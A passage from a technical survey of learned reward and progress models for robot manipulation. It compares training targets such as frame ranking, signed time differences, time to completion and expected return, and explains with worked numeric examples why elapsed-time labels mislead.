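Words are also too coarse for some tasks. A description may say that a peg is "at the hole" both when it is 2 mm too high and when it has started to go in. Memmel and colleagues list exact distances and spatial relations as a limitation of D&A, whose final model call receives only the text. The coffee task avoided this problem because the scale displayed the weight as a number. ProcVLM and SOLE-R1 still have the images when they compute the score, so they can in principle use details that their text leaves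 out.

### Cost and delay

Across 567 videos, D&A cost 1.5 to 6 cents and took 24 to 58 seconds per attempt, depending on the Gemini model. Scoring 100,000 recordings would cost $1,500 to $6,000, which is affordable for sorting a dataset, but the scores come too late to stop a robot in the middle of a mistake.

ProcVLM took 50 seconds to score a full RoboFAC video on one RTX A6000 graphics card. Once it had adapted to the tasks, it took about 80 seconds. Robometer took 139 seconds, and Qwen3.5-27B took almost 20 minutes on four cards. Each of these times covers many separate scores, so a single score takes much less time.

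ROVER's three-frame limit makes its total computation grow in proportion to the length of the video, rather than with the square of the length, as it would if every frame went into one prompt. R2VLM takes about the same time for each new score however long the task has been running, because it reads only four frames and its own notes. SOLE-R1 can also run during an attempt, but usually less often than the robot moves, and interpolation supplies the rewards for the movements in between. Its explanation and score may therefore miss a contact that begins and ends between two queries.

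## Learning from frame order, temporal distance and returns

A recording contains the order and timing of its frames, so researchers can train a reward model on it without writing explanations or dividing the task into steps. They have built four main kinds of training target from this information. The table shows each kind for frames 2 and 5 of a clean demonstration of the cup task, which has six frames one second apart and no fall.

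| Training target | Frames 2 and 5 |
|---|---|
| Frame ranking | Frame 5 should score higher than frame 2 |
| Signed change | +0.6 from frame 2 to frame 5, −0.6 from frame 5 to frame 2 |
| Time to completion | 4 seconds at frame 2, 1 second at frame 5 |
| Expected return, at −1 per second | −4 at frame 2, −1 at frame 5 |

On a clean demonstration, the last three targets contain nearly the same information. They differ once a robot works slowly, drops something or fails.

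### Ranking frames

The simplest target assumes only that a later frame of a successful demonstration should score higher than an earlier one. Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, trained on it with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning the results of pairwise contests into a strength for each contestant. Here the contestants are frames. A network gives each frame s a number u(s), called its utility, and the probability that frame i ranks above frame j is

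p(i above j) = exp u(sᵢ) / (exp u(sᵢ) + exp u(sⱼ)).

Training repeatedly picks two frames from one demonstration and minimises

−log p(later frame above earlier frame).

If the two utilities are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the later frame's utility is higher by 2, and rises to 2.13 if it is lower by 2. Nobody has to compare the frames by hand, because their order in the video determines which one should have the higher utility.

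The loss trains the network to put frames in order, but not to measure how much progress separates them. The later frame in a training pair is always labeled as better, so the network can keep lowering the loss by moving the utilities further apart. A utility gap of 4 therefore doesn't mean the robot made twice as much progress as a gap of 2. If the robot drops a cup just before it reaches the shelf, the loss also trains the network to score the later frame, with the cup fallen, above the earlier one, with the cup almost in place.

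To turn utilities into a reward, Yang and colleagues set the utility of the initial frame s₀ to 0 and used the probability that the current frame ranks above it, 1/(1 + exp(−u(s))). This reward was unreliable in scenes absent from the demonstrations. In a simple maze with 20 demonstrations of the route through it, the ranking network gave high scores to areas the demonstrations never visited, and moving towards higher scores did not always lead to the goal.

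Their remedy adds a classifier D, which estimates the probability that a frame came from a demonstration rather than from the robot's own attempts:

r(s) = log p(s above s₀) + α · (log D(s) − log(1 − D(s))).

The second term lowers the reward for scenes unlike the demonstrations. This stops the robot from collecting reward in unfamiliar places, but it also discourages good solutions that the demonstrators didn't use.

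On eight tasks from Meta-World, a simulated benchmark of tabletop manipulation, Rank2Reward clearly beat the other methods on four, roughly matched the best on two and did worse than the best on two. Yang and colleagues also tested six tasks on a real arm, comparing Rank2Reward with GAIL, which relies on a classifier alone and so resembles Rank2Reward without the ranking. GAIL learned reaching and pushing but failed to learn drawer opening, drawing or pushing around an obstacle, and it left 60% of the objects unswept in a sweeping task. Rank2Reward learned all six, which suggests that the ranking contributed a lot.

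Rank2Reward needs a separate reward for each task and uses no written instruction. Video-Language Critic (VLC), which Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Video-Language Critic*, built from CLIP's two encoders, applies a similar idea to many tasks at once. A further network reads the encoded frames and the instruction together and gives a score S to the video up to each frame. The training loss is

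L = L_match + (α/N) · Σ max(0, S(v₁:ₜ, c) − S(v₁:ₜ₊₁, c)),

where v₁:ₜ is the video up to frame t, c is the instruction, and the sum covers every step of N successful videos. L_match is CLIP's objective applied to videos, so it rewards the network for matching each video with its own instruction. The other term penalises any drop from one frame to the next. For scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, the sum is 0.1, because only the drop from 0.5 to 0.4 counts.

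VLC's ranking term doesn't penalize a constant score, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the scores of two frames apart even if nothing happened between them. The ranking term could be zero if every video had the same constant score, so the network has to learn from L_match what success looks like.

Alakuijala and colleagues trained VLC on 40 Meta-World tasks and used it to train policies for six others. They measured success after the amount of training it takes to solve each task with Meta-World's handwritten reward. Policies that received only a success signal succeeded 41% of the time, and those that also received VLC's score succeeded 72%. The best of five earlier reward models reached 59%. VLC helped much less when it was trained only on real-robot data from Open X-Embodiment. Average success over 25 tasks then rose from 58% to 63%, a difference about as large as the statistical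 uncertainty. The policies read object positions directly from the simulator, which made learning easier than it would be from camera images.

### Measuring the change between two frames

A ranking shows which frame is further along but not by how much. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, trained a network to predict the signed distance in time between two frames u and v of a demonstration with T frames:

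d = (v − u)/(T − 1).

The two frames can come in either order. When the later one comes first, the correct answer is negative, so every successful demonstration also supplies examples of movement away from the goal. Training samples each gap with probability proportional to 1/|v − u|, so short gaps appear more often than long ones. In a six-frame video, neighbouring frames make up 44% of the training pairs, compared with 20% if every gap were equally likely. The robot's reward is the predicted change between two consecutive frames, plus a bonus for success.

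TimeRewarder starts from CLIP's image network but takes no instruction, and it learns each task from 100 videos. It gave the highest success rate and the fastest learning on nine of ten Meta-World tasks. It also did better than Meta-World's handwritten reward on nine of the ten. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the handwritten reward giving little guidance before the gripper touches anything.

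The reversed pairs mattered most for tasks where the robot often failed to grasp an object. Without them, the robot succeeded much less often at putting a ball in a basket and pushing with a stick, because the network treated failed grasps as partial progress. In one selected example, a robot made the motion of opening a window without touching the handle. The scores of VIP and Rank2Reward rose anyway, while TimeRewarder's rose only when the robot moved the window.

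A fall looks slightly different from a demonstration played backwards, however. In a reversed video, the gripper carries the cup down to the table, whereas a dropped cup leaves the gripper empty in the air. The network has to generalise from reversed videos to real falls.

Two frames can also contain too little information to show how many steps remain. For example, a hand might pass the same point on its way to open a drawer, four steps before the end of the task, and again while withdrawing, one step before the end. If the two images are identical, the network's best estimate is the average, 2.5 steps, both times. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the network several recent frames instead of one.

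VLAC, from Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, adds an instruction to the pair of images. It starts from the VLM InternVL and trains on more than 4,000 hours of video, mostly of people. For frame i and a frame Δt steps later, the label is

c = Δt/(T − i),

the share of the remaining time that passes between them. From frame 2 to frame 5 of the clean cup demonstration, that is 3/4 = 0.75. Applied literally to the same pair in reverse, the formula gives −3/1 = −3, a loss of 300%.

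Zhai and colleagues also corrected some of the labels that time alone would give. They set the label to 0 when fewer than 1% of the pixels differ between two frames, and for the 5% of pairs that they combined with an instruction from another video. A separate output indicates whether the task is done. For this output, they labelled the first 80% of each video "not done" and the last 5% "done", and left out the rest because they couldn't tell exactly when each task had ended.

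With VLAC's rewards, the success rate on four real-robot tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. VLAC also chose the robot's actions, so the improvement doesn't measure the quality of its rewards alone.

### Chaining hops

Robo-Dopamine solves the problem with backward pairs by using a different denominator for each direction. Its General Reward Model receives the instruction, pictures of the initial scene and of the finished task, and pictures from before and after a change, from several cameras if available. It returns a "hop" between −1 and 1. With Φ for progress, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, define the hop from frame p to frame q as

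H(p, q) = (Φ(q) − Φ(p)) / (1 − Φ(p)) if q is later than p,

H(p, q) = (Φ(q) − Φ(p)) / Φ(p) if q is earlier than p.

A forward hop is measured as a fraction of the remaining distance, and a backward hop as a fraction of the progress already made. People marked the boundaries between subtasks, and each subtask received the same number of sample points, so a slow subtask counts the same as a quick one. The labels therefore depend less on speed than t/T does. The training set has 35 million samples from about 3,400 hours of video.

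To get a progress score, the system starts at 0 and applies one hop after another:

new Φ = Φ + (1 − Φ) · H if H ≥ 0,

new Φ = Φ + Φ · H if H < 0.

From a progress score of 0.4, a hop of +0.5 covers half of the remaining 0.6 and gives 0.7. A hop of −0.5 loses half of the 0.4 already made and gives 0.2. No hop can take the score below 0 or above 1. Equal and opposite hops don't cancel out. A hop of +0.5 followed by one of −0.5 takes the score from 0.4 to 0.7 and then to 0.35.

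### How errors accumulate

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues warn that errors can build up when a system infers progress from a chain of pairwise judgments. In the original cup video, for example, where the cup falls at frame 4, a model might get every hop right except the fall, for which it returns 0. The last column shows what would happen if the model predicted plain differences in progress and the system added them up.

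| Frame | Task state | Correct hop | Chained hops, fall missed | Added differences, fall missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | +0.30 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | +0.43 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.83 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | +0.44 | 0.78 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | +1.00 | 1.00 | 1.5 |

With added differences, the error of 0.5 stays until the end, and the score passes 1. With chained hops, the error shrinks to 0.28 at frame 5 and disappears at frame 6, because each later hop covers a share of the remaining progress, but the score at frame 5 is still much too high.

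Small errors in the same direction distort the score more. Suppose the robot stands still at 0.4 progress while the model makes 100 comparisons and returns +0.01 each time instead of 0. Each comparison removes 1% of the remaining distance, so the score rises to 1 − 0.6 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.78. Even errors that average zero cause some drift. If the model alternates between +0.01 and −0.01, the score reaches 0.48 after 200 comparisons, because below 0.5 a forward hop moves the score further than a backward hop of the same size.

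Tan and colleagues counter this drift with two direct comparisons. One measures the hop from the initial scene to the current frame, which equals the current progress because the initial scene has progress 0. The other measures the hop from the finished scene back to the current frame and adds 1. The final score is the average of these two estimates and the chained one. If both direct comparisons correctly give 0.4, and each new hop starts from the averaged score, the score for the robot that stands still settles at about 0.403 instead of drifting to 0.78.

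The direct comparisons also have errors, since the two pictures may be far apart in time and look very different. On three real-robot tasks, policies trained with the averaged score succeeded 85.0% of the time, compared with 70.0% for chained hops alone, 65.7% for the comparison with the initial scene, and 62.5% for the comparison with the finished scene. Chaining therefore did better than either direct comparison despite the drift, although policy success measures a score's accuracy only indirectly.

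If all three estimates miss a drop in task progress, their average will miss it too. In tests for their survey, Liang and colleagues found that the smaller Robo-Dopamine model detected fewer than half of the drops.

### Predicting the seconds left

RynnValue predicts how many seconds remain until the task is complete. If t_G is the moment of completion, the label for a frame at time t is

v = max(0, t_G − t).

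The label stays in seconds, so a frame three seconds before completion gets the same label in a short task as in a long one. The system reverses the sign of its prediction to use it as a score, so fewer seconds left means a higher score. Researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy developed the system and trained it on about 3 million clips from more than 7,000 hours of video. They divided long recordings into subtasks where the datasets marked them, and sometimes trimmed the end of a recording so that it stopped roughly when the task was completed.

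During training, RynnValue receives eight frames from a clip and predicts the time left at each. It could get many of these answers right without judging how far the task has advanced. If the frames are two seconds apart, the answers might be 14, 12, 10 and so on down to 0, and a model that knows one of them can work out the rest by counting. *RynnValue* describes three measures against such shortcuts:

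- **Random sampling.** The eight frames come from irregular times, so the correct answers might be 14, 13, 9, 8.5, 6, 3, 2.5 and 0 seconds, with no fixed step between them.
- **Shuffling.** In half of the training sequences, the frames are in random order. In the other half, they mostly move forwards but have a 30% chance of jumping back at each step. The position of a frame in the input therefore doesn't show when it occurred.
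- **An attention mask.** RynnValue computes each answer at special tokens placed after the corresponding frame. The mask lets these tokens use the instruction and the frames so far, but not the tokens that produce the other answers. Later frames can't use those tokens either, which would pass the information on indirectly. Without the mask, the model could extend a smooth curve from its earlier answers.

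The model also predicts the signed time between neighbouring input frames, much as TimeRewarder does. It learns to describe the video and judge whether it matches the instruction as well. The developers removed one component at a time and measured Kendall's tau on the 976 real-robot attempts where GVL had averaged 0.20.

| Version | Average Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.704 |
| Without descriptions and judgments in words | 0.622 |
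| Without the attention mask | 0.611 |
| Without the signed time between frames | 0.578 |
| Regular instead of random sampling | 0.207 |
| Without shuffling | 0.159 |

Randomly sampling and shuffling the frames mattered at least as much to RynnValue's result as predicting seconds left instead of a fraction from 0 to 1. The full model beat Robometer, which scored 0.655, while a version of Robometer trained only on progress labels scored 0.292. RynnValue's developers take this as support for predicting time left. But without shuffling, RynnValue did worse than the progress-only Robometer, even though it still predicted seconds.

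Unlike GVL, which shuffles frames when it scores a video, RynnValue needs shuffling only in training. For scoring, its developers give it the frames in chronological order and replace the special training mask with an ordinary one that lets each answer depend on earlier ones. They found that this ranked attempts better. The special mask seems to help during training by forcing the model to learn from the frames, after which earlier answers can help more than they hurt.

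The prediction error on unfamiliar tasks kept falling as the developers added new tasks to the training data, but it soon stopped falling when they added more recordings of tasks already in the data.

### Counting steps and hedging bets

Robots can also count the remaining control steps instead of seconds. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, trained PaLI, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, to predict the whole probability distribution of the number of steps to go. For an observation o at time t and a goal g that the robot reaches at time t′, the loss is

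−log p(t′ − t | o, g).

The distance d(o, g) is the average of the predicted distribution. As with VIP, the reward for a step is the decrease in this distance, d(o, g) − d(o′, g), where o′ is the next observation. The system counts the task as done when d falls below a very small number of steps.

A model that predicts the number of steps left can learn that dropping something delays the task, but only by averaging over many recordings. In any one successful recording, the number of steps left goes down at every step, even while the cup is falling. Across many recordings, there are usually only a few steps left when the cup is just below the shelf and many more when it is lying on the table. The training data therefore needs examples of scenes like the one after the fall, but these can come from demonstrations in which nothing was dropped.

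Ghasemipour and colleagues illustrate the predictions with a two-armed robot that has to push a peg into a socket. Just before the peg goes in, the distribution has a single narrow peak near zero. When the gripper lets go too early, the distribution spreads into several peaks, which correspond to a quick recovery and slower ones. It narrows again once the robot has the peg under control. In another recording, the socket starts to slip from the left gripper. The movement is barely visible, and only from one camera, but the distribution widens immediately.

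The average, d, doesn't show this spread. If the robot is equally likely to finish in 4 steps or 40, d is 22, although neither outcome takes 22 steps. Ghasemipour and colleagues use the average because, under the usual reward of −1 per step, −d is the value function of the policy that produced the training data. So d is the average number of steps that policy would take to finish, and it would be different for a faster or clumsier robot.

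When moving blocks around a table, robots that practised with this reward raised their success rate from 45% to 75%, using 10% more robot time than the demonstrations had taken. Robots given eight times as many demonstrations but no practice reached only 60%.

### Fitting the return

A model trained only on successful attempts always assumes that the task will be finished eventually. RECAP, a training method from the company Physical Intelligence, also learns from failures. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, used it to train a robot policy of that name, which they built on a VLM. For each attempt, a person records whether it succeeded, and the reward at step t is

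- 0 at the last step of a successful attempt,
- −C at the last step of a failed attempt, where C is a large number,
- −1 at every other step.

The return from step t is the sum of all rewards from t to the end of the attempt. In a successful attempt, it equals the negative of the number of steps left, as in the steps-to-go model. In a failed attempt, it also includes the penalty −C.

The value function is a smaller VLM that receives the camera images and the instruction and predicts this return. Amin and colleagues divide the possible returns into 201 ranges and train the model to give a high probability to the range that contains the observed return. The value is the average over the ranges, weighted by their probabilities. It is called a Monte Carlo estimate because the model learns from complete outcomes rather than from its own predictions.

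Suppose C is 300 and the recordings include ten very similar scenes in which the robot has a loose grip on a box. In eight, the robot finishes 50 steps later, and in two it fails after 100 steps. The returns are −50 and −400, so the value is 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × (−400) = −120. A scene in which the robot was certain to finish in 120 steps would have the same value. The value therefore combines the time left with the risk of failure, and neither can be worked out from it alone.

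RECAP uses the value function to judge actions. The advantage of an action compares what happened over the next N steps with what the value function expected:

A = (sum of the next N rewards) + V(N steps later) − V(now).

If ten steps bring the robot ten steps closer to finishing, the rewards add up to −10 and the value rises by 10, so the advantage is 0. The advantage is positive if the robot did better than usual for the recorded data. RECAP labels each action in the training data "positive" or "negative", depending on whether its advantage passes a threshold for the task, and the policy learns from both kinds. The robot then runs with the label set to "positive".

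For making espresso and folding varied laundry, the full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. People also corrected the robot during some training attempts, so the value function was not the only source of improvement.

### When the robot drops the cup

The targets differ when a robot drops a cup that it can easily pick up again. In this invented example, the robot is 4 seconds from finishing when the cup falls, and picking it up adds 8 seconds. Amin and colleagues scale each task's returns by the length of its longest episode, to run from −1 to 0. The table assumes that the longest episode lasts 200 seconds and that the reward before scaling is −1 per second.

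| Quantity | Before the fall | After it, if the robot can recover | After it, if the robot cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task state | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Time left | 4 s | 12 s | It never finishes |
| Expected return, scaled | −0.02 | −0.06 | Near −1 |

For the robot that can recover, the task state loses most of its value, the time left triples, and the expected return changes by only 0.04. All three results are correct. The change in return is small partly because of the scale. If the longest episode lasted 20 seconds, the return would fall from −0.2 to −0.6.

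When the cup falls, a progress score should drop, and an estimate of the time remaining should rise above 4 seconds because even an easy recovery takes time. A ranking model should place the fallen cup below the raised one, but there is no correct size for the gap between their scores. A model that predicts signed change should output a negative number. An expected return that barely changes would be right for the robot that can easily pick the cup up again, but it is a serious error for the robot that can't.

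The time left can even improve while the task state gets worse. In another of Ghasemipour and colleagues' recordings, the robot picked the peg up at an angle that made insertion impossible, so the predicted number of steps stayed high. When the robot dropped the peg, the prediction fell because the robot could now grasp it properly, even though the peg was no longer in the gripper. VIP instead measures distance to a goal image, so it can score a retreat before a new grasp as lost progress.

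A robot moving at half the speed needs twice as long to finish from the same scene, even though the task state is the same. Liang and colleagues point out that changing the speed alters the time left and changing the policy alters the expected return, so a difference in either value is not by itself evidence that a model has misjudged the scene.

A value function can be inaccurate when it is used for a policy other than the one it describes. If skilled operators recorded all the training data, they probably picked up a fallen cup within seconds, and a model trained on their recordings will predict a quick finish for any robot. Even if that prediction is right for the operators, it may be badly wrong for a robot that has never learned to pick up a cup lying on its side. RECAP reduces this mismatch by retraining the value function after the robot has collected new attempts, but the older demonstrations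 stay in the data. The predicted return therefore lies somewhere between the operators' return and the robot's.

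## Why elapsed time is a poor label for progress

Frame rankings, signed changes, times to completion and returns all take their training labels at least partly from elapsed time. The simplest such label, normalised time (t/T), is still widely used. In *UR-VC*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) identify two errors in it: it keeps rising when the robot stalls or undoes its own work, and the same task state gets different labels in fast and slow videos.

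In one recording, a robot smooths a piece of clothing on a table, then its grasp slips and the wrinkles come back, but the elapsed-time label keeps rising.

Elapsed time can give the same state very different labels in different videos. According to *SARM* (Chen, Yu et al., 2025), a fully flattened T-shirt can have a label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

The starting position alone can cause such a difference. In one task from *Progress Predicts Policy* (2026), a robot has to leave a plush doll lying on its back in the middle of a table. Demonstrations last about 17 seconds if the doll only needs pushing and about 28 seconds if it also needs turning over. If the robot turns the doll over first and then pushes it for the usual 17 seconds, a doll that lies on its back but off-centre is labelled 0 in the shorter video and 11/28 = 0.39 in the longer one. *Progress Predicts Policy* therefore uses the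 number of seconds left as the label for this task, which would be 17 in both videos. But the time left still depends on the operator's speed and goes down even during mistakes.

### Equal credit for every action

To judge an action, robot learning methods often look at how much the progress label changes over a fixed number of frames, H. With normalised time, the change is

(t + H)/T − t/T = H/T.

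The current time t cancels out, so every action in a video gets the same credit. In the six-frame cup video with H = 1, each step gets 1/6, including the step where the cup falls.

When elapsed time is the label, the progress gained over a fixed interval depends only on the video's length. Every 1.5-second action gains 0.05 in a 30-second video and 0.025 in a 60-second video. If a training method treats the actions with the largest gains as good examples, it will select every action in the shortest videos, including the mistakes.

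Selecting fast demonstrations can help. Chen and colleagues trained one policy on 200 hours of T-shirt folding and another on only the 20 hours of demonstrations that each took less than two minutes. The policy trained on all 200 hours folded a flattened shirt in 1 of 12 trials, while the one trained on fast demonstrations succeeded in 7 of 12. But neither could fold a crumpled shirt, which the robot has to flatten first.

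A reward model trained on t/T won't necessarily repeat every error in its labels. If the same scene appears in many videos with different labels, the model may learn something close to their average. But it can also reduce its training error by using details that happen to correlate with fast or slow videos. Zhao and colleagues warn that these could include the texture of the cloth or the speed of the robot's movements.

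### How a model learns the clock

Elapsed time is an especially useful shortcut. If every demonstration lasts between 45 and 55 seconds, a model can ignore the picture, divide the elapsed seconds by 50 and never be wrong by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It only needs an indication of elapsed time, such as the number of frames received. The networks that de Boer and colleagues fed with random noise had only this information to use.

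Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, examined a similar shortcut in robot policies. They did not test reward models, but their study shows how demonstrations can teach a model to rely on time. In one simulated task, a robot picks up a cube and places it on a target up to five times, then presses a button. In another, it carries a cube back and forth up to three times. The scene looks much the same before each repetition, so the policy needs a memory. The main policy they tested remembers 32 frames, spread evenly over the attempt and stamped with the time.

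In the demonstrations, elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed repetitions with 89% accuracy for the first task and 80% for the second, about twice the accuracy of always guessing the most common number. On real-robot demonstrations with a regular pace, the accuracy was over 92%. The demonstrations also contained almost no idle time, so a policy could rely on elapsed time in training without being penalised.

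Zhang and An then made the robot stand still twice during each attempt, for five seconds each time. Success fell from 47 to 16 out of 50 attempts on the first task and from 44 to 10 on the second. In nearly all the failures, the robot pressed the button too early. Success recovered when the researchers kept the frames of the pause out of the policy's memory, so the interruption itself did no harm. Even without a pause, multiplying the time stamps by 1.5 made the robot stop early, and multiplying them by 0.5 made it do extra repetitions.

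Removing the time stamps did not solve the problem. A policy trained without them still succeeded in only 21 and 14 attempts when the robot paused, because the frames of the pause took up space in its memory. Adding pauses to the training data made the policy worse at counting. Pauses did not affect memories that recorded completed sub-goals, but policies with such memories counted less well in ordinary attempts. All of these pauses were scripted in simulation, so the results do not show how often the problem occurs on real robots.

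A reward model that receives frames spread evenly over an attempt could learn the same shortcut. Training on t/T may even encourage it more strongly than training a policy does, because the label measures elapsed time, which is only a clue to the right action for a policy.

Time labels can still be good enough for some purposes. In *Rethink Before You Execute*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a progress monitor on t/T to decide whether a robot should continue its planned movements or make a new plan. The monitor compares the predicted rate of progress with the rate needed to finish in the usual time. On real robots, it raised the success rate on difficult tasks by 13.3 percentage points and reduced the number of new plans on easy tasks by 26.9% without lowering the success rate. But this use only requires the monitor to detect when progress is too slow, not to give the right score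 to a state such as a fallen cup.

### Averaging the labels of matching scenes

UR-VC, short for Unsupervised Robotic Value Correction, corrects the labels before anyone trains a model on them. It treats each time label as the true progress plus a timing error specific to that video. If many videos contain the same scene, averaging their labels should cancel out part of the error. The method has three steps for each frame:

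1. Search every other video for similar-looking frames, but only among those whose time labels are within 0.3 of the original frame's label.
2. Keep the best match from each video, provided that its similarity is at least 0.90. The similarity is the cosine between embeddings from SigLIP-2, an image-and-text model comparable to CLIP.
3. Replace the original label with the average label of these matches, or leave it unchanged if there are none.

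Suppose a frame of a flattened shirt is labelled 0.6, and the matching frames in four other videos are labelled 0.35, 0.35, 0.4 and 0.5. The new label is 0.4. Each video contributes only one match because neighbouring frames in a video share the same timing error, so including more of them wouldn't cancel the error.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 150 recordings of a robot flattening and folding clothes, where 98% of frames had a sufficiently similar match in another video. At 13.4% of frames, the corrected label fell by more than 0.02 over roughly the next 1.7 seconds. These drops may be real setbacks, which normalised time can't show because it never falls. But the recordings have no true progress labels, so it's unclear how many of the drops are correct.

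The corrected labels still had a 0.98 correlation with normalised time, partly because the method can't change any label by more than 0.3. This limit also prevents it from correcting large setbacks. In the cup video, the frame with the fallen cup is labelled 0.67. In clean demonstrations, the cup stands on the table only near the start, where the labels are more than 0.3 lower. Unless another video shows a cup on the table at a similar time, the method will find no correct match.

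In a test on a real robot, the researchers marked the 20% of frames with the largest corrected gains as positive examples. The resulting policy succeeded in 142 of 180 trials, compared with 131 for a policy trained without the marks. It did better on five of six table surfaces, but one tablecloth accounted for 8 of the 11 additional successes. The researchers did not train a policy with marks from uncorrected time labels, so the experiment does not show how much the correction itself contributed.

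### Giving each stage a fixed share

SARM, short for Stage-Aware Reward Modeling, reduces the differences between videos by using stages that people have marked. Chen and colleagues first calculate the average share of a video that each stage takes. If stage k runs from frame s to frame e, the label at frame t is

y = P + a · (t − s)/(e − s),

where a is the average share of stage k and P is the sum of the shares of all earlier stages.

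For T-shirt folding, the stages are grabbing the shirt (5%), moving it to the centre (5%), flattening it (25%), folding it (55%) and putting it in the corner (10%). A shirt that has just been flattened is therefore always labelled 0.35, however long the flattening took. Halfway through the folding stage, the label is 0.35 + 0.55/2 = 0.625.

These labels agree at the boundaries between stages, but within a stage they still rise with time. They also never fall. Chen and colleagues left out recordings with serious mistakes, so the only examples of falling progress came from frames played backwards.

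SARM's predicted score can still fall, because the model first identifies the stage and then estimates how much of that stage is complete. In one attempt, the robot nearly finished folding the shirt, then crumpled it up again and put it in the corner. SARM's score fell, whereas ReWiND, an earlier reward model trained on frame positions, gave the final scene a high score.

SARM correctly sorted 35 of 36 real attempts into successes, partial successes and failures, compared with 27 for ReWiND. The researchers also used each model's scores to weight different parts of the 200 hours of demonstrations. With SARM, the policy folded a flattened shirt in 10 of 12 trials and a crumpled one in 8 of 12. With ReWiND, it succeeded in 6 and 3 trials, respectively. SARM also has a separate network for identifying stages, so the labels may not account for the whole improvement.

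### Comparing moments within a video

Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, avoid having to put a number on a scene such as the fallen cup by using comparisons between moments of the same video as training labels. Annotators mark four kinds of events:

| Event | What the scores should do |
|---|---|
| Stall | Stay about the same |
| Setback with recovery | Be lower during the setback than before it and after the recovery |
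| No further progress | Not rise above the score at the last real advance |
| Setback without recovery | Stay below the score before the setback |

The annotators judge the state of the task rather than the robot's movement. A failed grasp is not a setback if the robot wasn't already holding something, and a recovery counts only once the robot has restored what it lost, even if it starts moving again sooner.

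For a setback with recovery, the training penalty on a frame with score p is

max(0, p − min(p_before, p_after) + m)²,

where p_before and p_after are the model's scores before the setback and after the recovery, and m is the minimum gap between them and p. Suppose a model gives frames 3, 4 and 5 of the cup video their normalised times of 0.50, 0.67 and 0.83. With m = 0.1, the penalty on frame 4 is (0.67 − 0.50 + 0.1)² = 0.073. If the other two scores stay the same, the penalty disappears once frame 4 scores 0.40 or less.

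The comparisons don't set the overall scale, so Event2Reward still uses time labels for successful videos without marked events. A version that continued its training on comparisons alone produced scores with an average range of only 0.0021 within a video, too little for a useful reward. With both kinds of labels, the average range was 0.51.

Nie and colleagues measured the effect of the comparisons by training robots on four simulated tasks. The average success rate over the course of training was 36.7% with both time labels and comparisons, and 19.6% with time labels alone. When they kept the additional recordings but switched off the penalty, it was 19.1%, so the comparisons produced the improvement. Labels that only ranked whole attempts brought no improvement either, at 19.4%.

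In four sets of simulated tasks, success with the full model was 10 to 14 percentage points higher than with the best alternative reward model in each set. After 30 minutes of training on real robots, average success on precise insertion tasks was 60.0% with the full model and 37.8% with Robometer. On other manipulation tasks, it was 90.0% and 81.7%.

The model still gets many setbacks wrong. On recordings where the robot never recovered, the version from the label experiment satisfied 54% of the comparisons, up from 42% with time labels alone. Evidently, a reward that often fails to drop after a mistake can still help a robot learn.

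### Lowering the target during a mistake

Wang and colleagues instead assign a number to every frame of a mistake. They train a progress model, REMORA, on ReSTEP, their dataset of 3,156 recordings of parcel and medicine-bottle handling.

As in SARM, each stage has a fixed share of the total progress, and the target normally rises in a straight line from the start of the stage to its end. During a mistake, it falls by

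β = min(α, v/L)

per frame, where α is the rate at which it was rising, v is its value just before the mistake and L is the length of the mistake in frames. The v/L term prevents the target from falling below 0. Afterwards, the target rises at a new rate,

α⁺ = (B − (v − βL)) / (d − c),

so that it reaches the planned value B at the end of the stage. Here c is the frame where the mistake ends and d is the frame where the stage ends.

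Suppose the target should rise from 0.4 to 0.8 over a stage of 100 frames. The target rises by 0.004 per frame and reaches 0.6 at frame 50, when the robot drops the cup. If the mistake lasts 20 frames, the target falls by β = min(0.004, 0.6/20) = 0.004 per frame, to 0.6 − 20 × 0.004 = 0.52. To reach 0.8 in the remaining 30 frames, it then rises by 0.28/30, or about 0.0093, per frame.

The target now falls during a mistake, but the size of the drop depends on how long the mistake lasts, not on how much progress the robot lost. If the cup has fallen back to the table, the task state may be 0.1 while the target is still 0.52. At the recording speed of 30 frames per second, the mistake would have to last more than four seconds for the target to reach 0.1. Wang and colleagues describe these values as a proxy for setbacks and recovery.

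### Choosing between two plausible stages

Even with good labels, a model may be unable to tell from the picture whether a gripper is reaching for the first of three cups or the last. Suppose the correct score is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Training that minimises squared error then favours a score of 0.5, which is certain to be wrong, because its average squared error is 0.09. Choosing either 0.2 or 0.8 would be right half the time, but the average squared error would be 0.18.

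REMORA avoids this by predicting a probability for each of 201 scores between 0 and 1. It finds the peaks in this distribution and chooses the one closest to its previous estimate. If the previous estimate was 0.25 and there are peaks at 0.2 and 0.8, it chooses 0.2. The estimate can still fall after a mistake if a lower peak replaces the old one. But if REMORA has chosen the wrong peak, this rule may keep it there. The model also carries a visual memory from frame to frame, which can help it identify the right stage.

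The next table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1. All three versions learned from the same targets, and the second uses the median of REMORA's distribution instead of choosing a peak.

| Model | Parcels | Medicine bottles |
|---|---|---|
| REMORA | 0.0110 | 0.0331 |
| REMORA with the median | 0.0109 | 0.0604 |
| SARM | 0.0177 | 0.0347 |

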